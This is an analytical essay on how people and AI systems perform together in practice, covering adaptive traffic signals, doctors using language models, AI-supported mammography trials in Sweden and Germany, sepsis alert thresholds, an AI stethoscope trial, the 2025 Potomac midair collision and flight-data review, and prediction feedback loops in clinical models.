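Google's Green Light recommends a new timing for a traffic signal, an engineer reviews it once, and the signal may then repeat it for months. The engineer has plenty of time to decide and knows things that vehicle tracks don't show, such as a policy of favouring buses.

Adaptive traffic lights change too often for people to approve each cycle. A light with a 90-second cycle goes through 960 cycles a day, so a city with 1,200 junctions controlled this way would have more than 1.1 million cycles to approve daily. At ten seconds each, that is 3,200 hours of work a day, or 400 people on eight-hour shifts. Mistakes are also small and easy to reverse, since a poorly chosen green light wastes some seconds and the next cycle can correct it.

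Engineers still make decisions about adaptive lights by setting limits in advance, such as San Anselmo's list of allowed timings or Beijing's 15-second maximum extension. The minimum crossing time for pedestrians should also be a fixed limit, because a mistake could kill someone.

Limits don't prevent small errors from adding up. A system that gives a side street slightly too little green time in every cycle can repeat that error 960 times a day without any single decision looking wrong. Engineers therefore need to review each street's total delay as well as individual timings.

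### When a pair beats both partners

Complementarity requires the pair to do better than whichever partner is better alone. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, write this as an inequality, which in simplified form is

result of the pair > max(result of the person alone, result of the machine alone)

Suppose a machine is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and a person reviews all its answers. The person corrects 60 of its 100 errors but wrongly overrides 90 of its correct answers. The pair then gets

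900 + 60 − 90 = 870

cases right, 30 fewer than the machine alone. The pair gains only if wrongful overrides stay below 60. This is easy to overlook, because the reviewer caught most of the machine's errors and agreed with 90% of its correct answers.

A better machine leaves less room for wrongful overrides. The table assumes that the person always corrects 60% of the machine's errors.

| Machine alone is right on | Errors corrected | Wrongful overrides must stay below |
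|---|---|---|
| 700 of 1,000 | 180 | 25.7% of correct answers |
| 900 of 1,000 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 990 of 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |

A reviewer who improved on an early version of the software may therefore make a later version worse while working exactly as before.

If the cases are yes-or-no questions and the person overrides the machine whenever the two disagree, the pair's score of 870 is the person's own score, and the machine adds nothing. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 960. A reviewer who overrode the machine only when very sure might correct 40 of its errors and spoil 20 of its correct answers, for a score of 920. The gain therefore depends on knowing when the machine is likely to be wrong, which is a different skill from being good at the task.

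Counting correct answers also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the 60 corrections caught missed cancers and the 90 wrongful overrides led to extra scans for healthy people, a hospital might reasonably prefer 870 correct answers to 900.

### Experiments up to 2023

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers, they kept 74. These 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, reported 106 experiments and 370 separate results. To compare tasks scored in different ways, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

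| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Pair against the better partner, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Pair against the better partner, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than its stronger partner would have done alone. Pairs did better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, and worse when it was the AI.

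Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the pair 90%. If the two partners' errors were independent, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Both tasks left the pair plenty of room to improve on either partner alone, but people knew when to trust the machine only with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging this.

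Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Choosing among fixed options produced losses. Creative tasks such as writing produced a small average gain that could be due to chance.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better. Results varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers rather than professionals.

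The AI systems tested in these experiments are now outdated. But if a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the stronger of the two, giving the person the final decision has probably become a worse choice as models have improved, at least when both see the same information.

### Doctors with language models

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that found this problem among doctors. Fifty physicians diagnosed patients from written case histories, some with a large language model and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

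One proposed explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to question the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working together. The doctor and the model each analysed the case. The model then listed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticised both. One group of doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and the other group gave theirs first.

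| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then used the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI alone scored highest, though the difference from the doctors using it was not statistically significant. The new way of working let doctors catch up with the model, a large improvement on the 2024 result, but it didn't produce complementarity.

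Among doctors who answered before consulting the AI, the consultation raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. A hospital would want to know how dangerous those 12 changes were.

The trial also exposed a flaw in using the model as a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked how often the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the model analysed the case first and in 48% when it had already received the doctor's answer. An analysis influenced by the doctor's answer is a poor check on it, but a hospital can avoid this by having the model analyse the case before receiving that answer, even if the doctor sees the result only later.

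Far stronger models have replaced GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so AI alone probably now has a bigger lead over unaided doctors on written cases. That lead isn't enough reason for a hospital to let AI run consultations, because a written case already contains the relevant facts, while a real patient may not mention the important symptom until a doctor asks the right question or presses on the right spot. It would be sensible for hospitals to have doctors gather that information, but to be more cautious about letting them overrule the model's reasoning from it.

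### Sweden's trial of AI in breast screening

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors detect disease comes from breast screening and colonoscopy. Researchers have also tested ways to divide the work between doctors and AI most thoroughly in breast screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) because one reader may miss a cancer. This takes a lot of time from radiologists, who are in short supply, even though more than 99 in 100 of the women screened have no cancer that the readers can find.

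The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual two readers or to a system that works as follows.

1. Software gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of mammograms would receive each score.
2. One radiologist reads those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they can switch on marks around suspicious areas, but only after reading the images without them.
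4. Radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, and can refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues. For roughly the riskiest 1%, their instructions are to recall her unless the software is obviously wrong.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, on cancers that appeared between screenings.

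| | With AI | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Chance is very unlikely to explain the extra detections.

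An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear screening and before the next one. Some of these are cancers that the readers missed, so the rate is a good test of whether cutting the number of readings does harm. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out an increase that large, but it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

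The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Many of the others may be slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have found anyway. Some might never have caused trouble, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive (they had grown into surrounding tissue), and the number of lowest-grade non-invasive cancers did not increase. A better test will be whether women in the AI group have fewer cancers at their next screening.

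The radiologists often overrode the software's suggestions. Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists, despite their instructions, recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in the highest-risk group. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the existing 1,110.

The trial changed the number of readers and gave them scores and marks at the same time, so it can't show which change accounted for the extra cancers found. It also used one make of X-ray machine and one AI product, and most of the 16 radiologists were very experienced. A programme with different equipment or less experienced readers might not get the same results.

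### Germany's PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI for each one. The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted them to look again.

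This arrangement lets the radiologist form a view before the software shows an alert that contradicts it. In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, although the second reader might have caught some of those cancers anyway. About 38% of the women recalled this way had cancer, compared with 15% of all women recalled in the study.

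The comparison with ordinary reading is less reliable than the Swedish one because the researchers did not randomly assign women to groups. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms the AI had tagged as normal and then switched to their old software, which had better tools for difficult images. The researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read each mammogram.

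| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in cancers found and turns a large increase in recalls into a slight decrease. Subtracting cancers from recalls gives adjusted false alarms of about 31 per 1,000 with AI and 33 without. The gain in detection is probably real, because Eisemann and colleagues got similar results when they tested the adjustment in several ways, and the Swedish trial found a similar benefit. The finding on recalls depends more on the adjustment. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

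Cancers that had not invaded surrounding tissue made up 0.6 of the extra 1.0 per 1,000, a much larger share than in Sweden, so unnecessary treatment is a bigger worry here.

PRAIM did not reduce the number of readings, though radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on others. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, there would have been 56.7% fewer readings and 15% fewer recalls than without AI. The adjusted gain in cancers found would have shrunk only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

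### Whether anyone should read the low-risk mammograms

In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. At two readings of 39 seconds each, radiologists spent roughly 170 hours for each cancer they found this way. The same hours might save more lives if radiologists spent them on suspicious cases or on shortening the wait for tests.

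Careful readers might have found more than those 20, however. Among mammograms tagged as normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, where they saw the tag, and 0.23 per 1,000 in the comparison group, where they didn't. The numbers are small and the groups weren't randomly assigned, but the tag may have made some readers less careful.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI as the only initial reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that AI and one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, while AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Radiologists still met to decide which of the women flagged by the AI to recall. This study comes closer to testing complementarity than MASAI or PRAIM, neither of which measured the AI by itself. Keeping one radiologist seems to help a little, but a country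 with very few radiologists might accept AI alone because it found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists.

As with Epic's sepsis model, a new site may need its own threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's system ran at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service without affecting care, its threshold needed recalibrating because the mammograms differed from earlier ones. A much larger British trial, planned for 700,000 women at 30 sites, will test AI in place of the second reader, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

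For now, a screening programme with enough staff has good reason to copy the Swedish arrangement and keep one radiologist reading the low-risk mammograms. If a new X-ray machine made the software tag cancers as normal, that radiologist might notice within days. If nobody read those mammograms, the first sign might be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later.

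## Getting a warning to someone who can act on it

A correct warning helps only if it reaches someone who believes it and can still act on it. When the German screening software's result differed from a radiologist's, the radiologist was already looking at the mammogram and could recheck it immediately. Most warnings, however, reach people who are busy with something else. A sepsis alert may appear while the doctor is treating another patient. Other people may lack the authority to act, such as an analyst who spots a dangerous pattern in flight records but can't change a flight path.

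### Choosing how often an alarm sounds

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients and 200 of them (2%) develop sepsis. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises 160 true alerts and 980 false ones, so only 14% of its alerts are correct. At ten minutes per alert, doctors would spend 190 hours on them.

The hospital can change this by moving the threshold, the risk score at which the model raises an alert. The same model might then perform as follows.

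| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% | 180 | 1,960 | 8% |
| Medium | 80% | 90% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| High | 60% | 97% | 120 | 294 | 29% |
| Very high | 40% | 99% | 80 | 98 | 45% |

Going from medium to high removes 686 false alerts but misses another 40 patients with sepsis, which is about 17 fewer false alerts for each additional patient missed. Going from high to very high removes only 196 false alerts and misses 40 more patients, or about five fewer false alerts per patient. The first change might be worth making on a very busy ward. The second is much harder to defend, since untreated sepsis can kill and five unnecessary checks take less than an hour.

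This comparison assumes that staff respond equally well at every threshold. In practice, people who hear many alarms that need no action often respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem called alert fatigue. If staff acted promptly on 60% of alerts at the medium threshold and 90% at the high one, they would treat 96 patients early at the medium threshold and 108 at the high one, so the less sensitive alarm would help more people. To know which threshold helps more patients, a hospital has to measure how often and how quickly staff act on alerts, as well as how accurate the model is.

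A hospital can also send alerts first to a nurse, who can screen them by looking at the patient. Suppose the nurse spends three minutes on each of the 1,140 alerts at the medium threshold, passes on 90% of the true ones and dismisses 80% of the false ones. Doctors would then receive 144 true alerts and 196 false ones, so 42% would be correct. Both the number of true alerts and the share that are correct would be higher than at the high threshold, but the screening would take 57 hours of nursing time.

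### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

The best-known favourable evidence for a machine-learning sepsis alert comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts, a high rate for any hospital alarm, and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

In a 2022 study, Adams, Henry and colleagues looked at 6,877 patients with sepsis for whom TREWS had raised an alert before anyone started antibiotics. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter for those whose alert was confirmed within three hours. Their hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction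 of 18.7%, which corresponds to a rate of about 14.3% compared with 17.6%.

Every patient in the comparison had an alert, and the groups differed in how quickly a clinician confirmed it, so these results don't prove that the alerts saved lives. Doctors probably confirm sepsis faster when the signs are typical and the ward is well staffed, and both could improve a patient's chances anyway. A patient with several other serious illnesses is harder to diagnose and also more likely to die. The researchers could adjust only for differences that appeared in the records. A hospital would need to compare patients with and without an alert to find out what installing one does.

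Arabi and colleagues did this in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024), a trial covering 60,055 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The trial used a stepped design, with every ward eventually getting the alert, in random order. The software ran silently on each ward until its turn came. The alert was much simpler than TREWS. It looked for at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

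After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alert (95% interval 7% to 23%). Staff were also more likely to measure lactate and order intravenous fluids within 12 hours, which could plausibly explain the lower mortality. But kidney replacement therapy and infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel bacterium that often follows antibiotic use, became more common. The trial overlapped with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which could affect the comparison because, in a stepped design, most patients without the alert come from the earlier months and most with it from the later ones. Statistical adjustment may not fully remove this difference.

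I still give this trial more weight than the TREWS study on whether alerts can save lives, because the timing of each ward's alert rollout was random. The trial also suggests that a crude rule can be useful if staff respond to it. It doesn't show that a more accurate model, such as the current version of Epic's, would save more lives.

### A stethoscope that doctors rarely used

Sometimes a warning never appears because nobody switches on the machine. The TRICORDER trial tested a stethoscope that records 15 seconds of the heart's sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then give yes-or-no results for a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), and valve disease.

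In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 British general practices, 96 of them to receive the stethoscope and training. Over 12 months, practices with the stethoscope diagnosed new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the device didn't detectably increase diagnoses. It also didn't shift them from hospital admissions to earlier detection in the community, which was the other main hope.

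Low use is the obvious explanation. The trial's published design let clinicians decide when to use the stethoscope. In a year, 972 of them recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each, in practices with 701,933 registered patients. Even if every examination was of a different patient, fewer than 2% of registered patients were examined with it.

But I doubt low use explains everything. According to Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, practices with the device recorded 1,342 new cases of heart failure. If one examination in 100 had uncovered a case doctors would otherwise have missed, the examinations would have added about 127 diagnoses, a rise of roughly 10%. The upper end of the trial's interval is a rise of only 2%. So the examinations that did take place seem to have added few diagnoses, perhaps because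 doctors mostly used the stethoscope on patients they already planned to send for tests.

That would also fit the trial's finding that using the stethoscope was associated with higher detection of all three conditions. Doctors chose whom to examine, and would naturally choose patients who seemed likely to have heart trouble.

The device itself may work well when someone is assigned to use it. In *Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening* (2026), study coordinators recorded the heart sounds of 357 patients at risk of heart disease. The software detected 92.3% of significant valve disease, while primary care clinicians with ordinary stethoscopes detected 46.2%. Those detection rates are based on only about 13 cases, and the software's specificity was lower, at 86.9% compared with 95.6% for the clinicians.

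The Mayo Clinic's heart-screening trial avoided low use because its software read electrocardiograms that doctors had already ordered, so nobody had to remember to pick up a new device during a short appointment. A practice adopting the stethoscope could get some of the same benefit by having a nurse use it on every patient over a certain age who comes in for a blood pressure check.

### The collision near Reagan airport

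On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) spent a year investigating the causes. Its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes the collision as the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

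The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum height of 200 feet (61 metres). The jet was about to land on runway 33, and planes landing there cross Route 4. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), calculates that a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet (23 metres) below a jet on the normal descent. The gap would be smaller if the helicopter drifted towards the middle of the river.

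Permitted errors in the helicopter's altimeter system could eliminate that gap. The crew probably saw an altitude reading about 100 feet too low, and the aircraft collided at 278 feet. Anyone with the charts and the altimeter tolerances could have found this danger without AI or even flight records.

### What the records contained

The flight records did show how often aircraft came close. After the accident, analysts reviewed 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024 and counted how often a plane and a helicopter came within certain distances of each other.

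| Horizontal distance under | Vertical distance under | Encounters | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile (1,852 m) | 400 feet (122 m) | 15,214 | 390 |
| 600 feet (183 m) | 400 feet (122 m) | 210 | 5.4 |
| 1,500 feet (457 m) | 200 feet (61 m) | 85 | 2.2 |

Not all of the 15,214 encounters were near-collisions. In many of them, the helicopter's pilot may have seen the plane and kept a safe distance, but the radar data don't show whether that happened. The 85 closer encounters are more worrying. On average, a commercial plane and a helicopter came that close about once every two weeks, and in every case the plane was arriving.

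Other data pointed to the same problem. A separate analysis of 523 helicopter flights on the northern section of Route 4 found that 49% went above the maximum height at some point. Pilots also reported close calls. Each crew saw at most its own encounter, but pooled records can reveal a pattern across encounters.

One common safety measure, the rate of collision-avoidance instructions, was falsely reassuring about Reagan airport. Airliners carry a system that warns the crew of nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, instructs them to climb or descend. Reagan had 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7, which placed it near the middle of the ranking, at 114th of 257 airports. But the system gives no such instructions below 900 feet, and planes approaching runway 33 were lower than that when they crossed Route 4.

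### What people did with the warnings

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had a tool called Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA) for finding risky encounters between aircraft. It calculates a risk index from how close two aircraft are, how close they are likely to get and how fast they are approaching each other, then sends the riskiest encounters to human reviewers.

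The NTSB's analysis of the midair collision near DCA airport attributes the failure to the FAA's review of flagged events rather than to ARIA, the tool that flagged them. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, told Congress that ARIA flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions. Broderick's *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident* instead reported that the tool itself had found no near-collisions among more than 800 incidents.

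That was about 24 events a month, so the number from this airport alone hardly explains the failure. The bigger problem seems to be that the reviews, as Homendy describes them, were subjective and focused largely on compliance with regulations. Controllers at Reagan usually relied on visual separation, in which a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. The FAA sets no minimum distance for visual separation, so two aircraft could pass dangerously close without breaking a distance rule.

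The FAA also missed a simpler opportunity, the yearly review of helicopter route charts that its own rules require. It could not give the NTSB any documents showing that anyone had reviewed the Washington chart, and the NTSB found no evidence that the reviews took place.

The airport's controllers understood the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. Members told investigators that they got little or no explanation of why the FAA didn't adopt the idea. One remembered hearing that the route had to stay for government continuity or security. The NTSB could not obtain any record of the request or a reply.

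In 2022 the group made a more modest request. It used ARIA reports to pick out three places where a collision was more likely, including the one where the aircraft would later collide, and asked the FAA to mark them as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA's charting office refused because hotspots were for ground movements and were not in the specification for that type of chart. The tool had flagged events, and experienced controllers had interpreted them correctly and proposed a simple response, but the charting office treated their warning as a question about chart symbols.

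Other people who could have acted never saw the data. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had no access to ARIA's distance data, and the Army didn't take part in the FAA's main data-sharing programme. Helicopter operators often didn't know when they had triggered a collision alert in an airliner. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures, which suggests that telling the people involved can reduce the risk.

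### The last two minutes

The tower staff could not have moved Route 4 that night, but they still had chances to prevent the collision. One controller was handling both helicopters and planes, although enough staff were on duty to split the work. He later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. About 90 seconds before it, he was responsible for 12 aircraft.

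| Time before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot says he sees it and asks for visual separation, which the controller approves. |
| 26 seconds | A conflict alert sounds and flashes in the tower. |
| 20 seconds | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
| 19 seconds | The jet's collision-avoidance system announces "Traffic, traffic". |
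| 17 seconds | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter presses a microphone switch and blocks part of the message. |
| 1 second | The jet's crew apparently see the helicopter. |

The NTSB concluded that the instructor pilot had probably identified the wrong plane. Five planes were approaching in the dark, and from the helicopter they looked like points of light close together. The word "circling" in the controller's first message would have been a clue that the jet was heading for runway 33, but poor radio reception cut it out. Only 5–7% of planes arriving from the south had landed on that runway in the previous year, so the pilot had good reason to look towards the main runway.

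Under visual separation, one pilot's mistake thus led the controller to believe that the helicopter would avoid the jet. He never warned the jet's crew, who couldn't hear the helicopter's replies because it was transmitting on another frequency. Their own system's "Traffic, traffic" warning didn't include a direction, and they were trained not to manoeuvre on that warning alone.

These failures and the failure to analyse the data need different remedies. A second controller or a clearer instruction might have saved the two aircraft that night, but the next helicopter would still have had only 75 feet of separation. Moving the route would have made the same mistakes much less dangerous. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists both kinds of failure in its probable cause, starting with the route's position and the FAA's failure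 to review it or act on recommendations.

### An alarm that sounds too often

Controllers at Reagan told investigators that conflict alerts were common and often sounded when aircraft were already moving apart. In the half hour before the collision, an alert was audible during 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions, though some of these transmissions picked up the same continuing alert.

Homendy cites an estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts are nuisances. It comes from a 2007 study of 607 alerts at 22 air traffic facilities, so it may not match the rate at Reagan in 2025. Many of the nuisance alerts were correct by the software's rules but gave controllers no useful information. When controllers acted on a conflict, they had usually done so before the alarm sounded. Still, if only 13–19% of alerts are useful, controllers are in much the same position as doctors with the sepsis model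 at its medium threshold.

The evidence that alert fatigue caused the collision is weak. The controller responded about six seconds after the alarm began, and he spent part of that time finishing an exchange with another helicopter. That was quick compared with a separate study of expert tower controllers, in which average times to notice an abnormal event ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. But his response was inadequate. He asked whether the helicopter could see the jet, when the rules called for a safety alert giving the other aircraft's position and, if possible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend. The NTSB thinks the question took less mental effort at a moment when he had little to spare.

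A higher threshold would therefore have been a poor remedy. It would have reduced nuisance alerts but could also have delayed this one, which came only 26 seconds before impact. The NTSB instead recommends alerts that differ by severity. Three algorithms can trigger the alarm, some by predicting where aircraft are going and others from their current positions, but all produce the same sound and flashing letters. A distinct alarm for the most urgent conflicts would save the controller from working out how serious each one is.

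The jet's system involves a similar trade-off. Its designers switched off instructions to climb or descend at low altitude partly because normal traffic near airports would trigger so many of them. In simulations of this accident, a newer system that could give instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%, but the simulations covered only this one scenario, in which the crew needed an instruction. The NTSB has sensibly asked the FAA to study whether lowering the limit is feasible before requiring the change, because an unnecessary instruction to climb could disrupt a safe landing.

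### A public record of close encounters

The NTSB also recommends that the FAA create an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of where they happen. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that no standard definition existed and that early and later counts for the airport conflicted. The count for the same 39 months of flights was either 85 or 15,214, depending on the distances used to define an encounter. With a fixed definition, analysts could compare airports and see whether a route was getting more dangerous.

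A second recommendation is that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in a near-collision or a collision-avoidance alert. This may help more than the database in the short term, because a helicopter operator could change its procedures within days without searching for its own flights.

Publication would let airlines, the Army and outside researchers look for patterns without depending on the FAA's reviewers. But the controllers who proposed the hotspots already had the data they needed, and a database wouldn't have required the charting office to suggest another way of marking the hotspots. About six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport, and it later added cautionary areas to the helicopter chart. Controllers would have a better chance of getting such changes before an accident if a named official had to answer each local safety proposal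 in writing, with reasons, by a deadline.

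## When acting on a prediction changes what was predicted

When people can act on a prediction, their actions may change whether the predicted event happens. A doctor who learns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse may prevent it, and drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it. This feedback loop also changes the data that a hospital or traffic authority later uses to judge the prediction.

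A prediction is self-defeating when people act on it to prevent the outcome, and self-fulfilling when their actions bring the outcome about. Self-defeating predictions make a model look wrong, while self-fulfilling ones make it look right, so an organisation that judges models only by their accuracy after launch could drop one that helps people and keep one that harms them.

### Why a useful warning can look inaccurate

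*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether ward patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond to a high score by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid. If the treatment prevents the drop in blood pressure, the prediction is recorded as a false alarm.

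Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk for 100 patients and a 10% risk for another 100, and both predictions are accurate as long as staff do nothing new. Early treatment then halves the first group's risk to 20%.

| | Staff do nothing new | Staff treat the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients whose blood pressure falls | 40 | 20 |
| Low-risk patients whose blood pressure falls | 10 | 10 |
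| AUC | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Acting on the model has prevented 20 of the 50 cases. But the model now seems to overestimate the high-risk group's risk by a factor of two and to be worse at telling the two groups apart. If a better treatment lowered the high-risk group's risk to 10%, the AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

### An accurate model that harms patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that the reverse can also happen. In their example, a cancer centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the side effects are hard on people who have little time left. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and keeps the treatment for patients with the best outlook. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, but they also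 respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who gain most from it.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 40 of the second live for six months. Without it, the numbers are 65 and 20.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | All survivors | AUC |
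|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as before the model | 70 | 40 | 110 | 0.65 |
| Only slow tumours, as the model's users decide | 70 | 20 | 90 | 0.75 |
| Only fast tumours | 65 | 40 | 105 | 0.63 |

The AUC in the second row comes from comparing each of the 90 survivors with each of the 110 patients who died, which makes 9,900 pairs. In 70 × 80 = 5,600 pairs, the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 3,700 pairs both had the same kind of tumour, and each of these ties counts as half:

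(5,600 + 1,850) / 9,900 ≈ 0.75

The new rule causes 20 more deaths and raises the AUC. Treating only the fast tumours would use the same number of radiotherapy places and save 15 more people than the centre's rule, but it has the lowest AUC of the three.

External validation would not have prevented this. The model's predictions were correct for a hospital that treated everyone, and they would probably have been correct at a second hospital that did the same. Testing the model at either hospital would not show what happens when doctors start to withhold treatment.

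Another common check is calibration, which tests whether about 40% of the patients with a predicted 40% chance of survival survive. Here only 20% of patients with fast tumours now survive, so this check would at least reveal that something had changed. But the staff could easily conclude that the model had overestimated survival from the start. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference to the outcome. A hospital that hopes its model will alter outcomes should therefore worry if the predictions stay perfectly calibrated.

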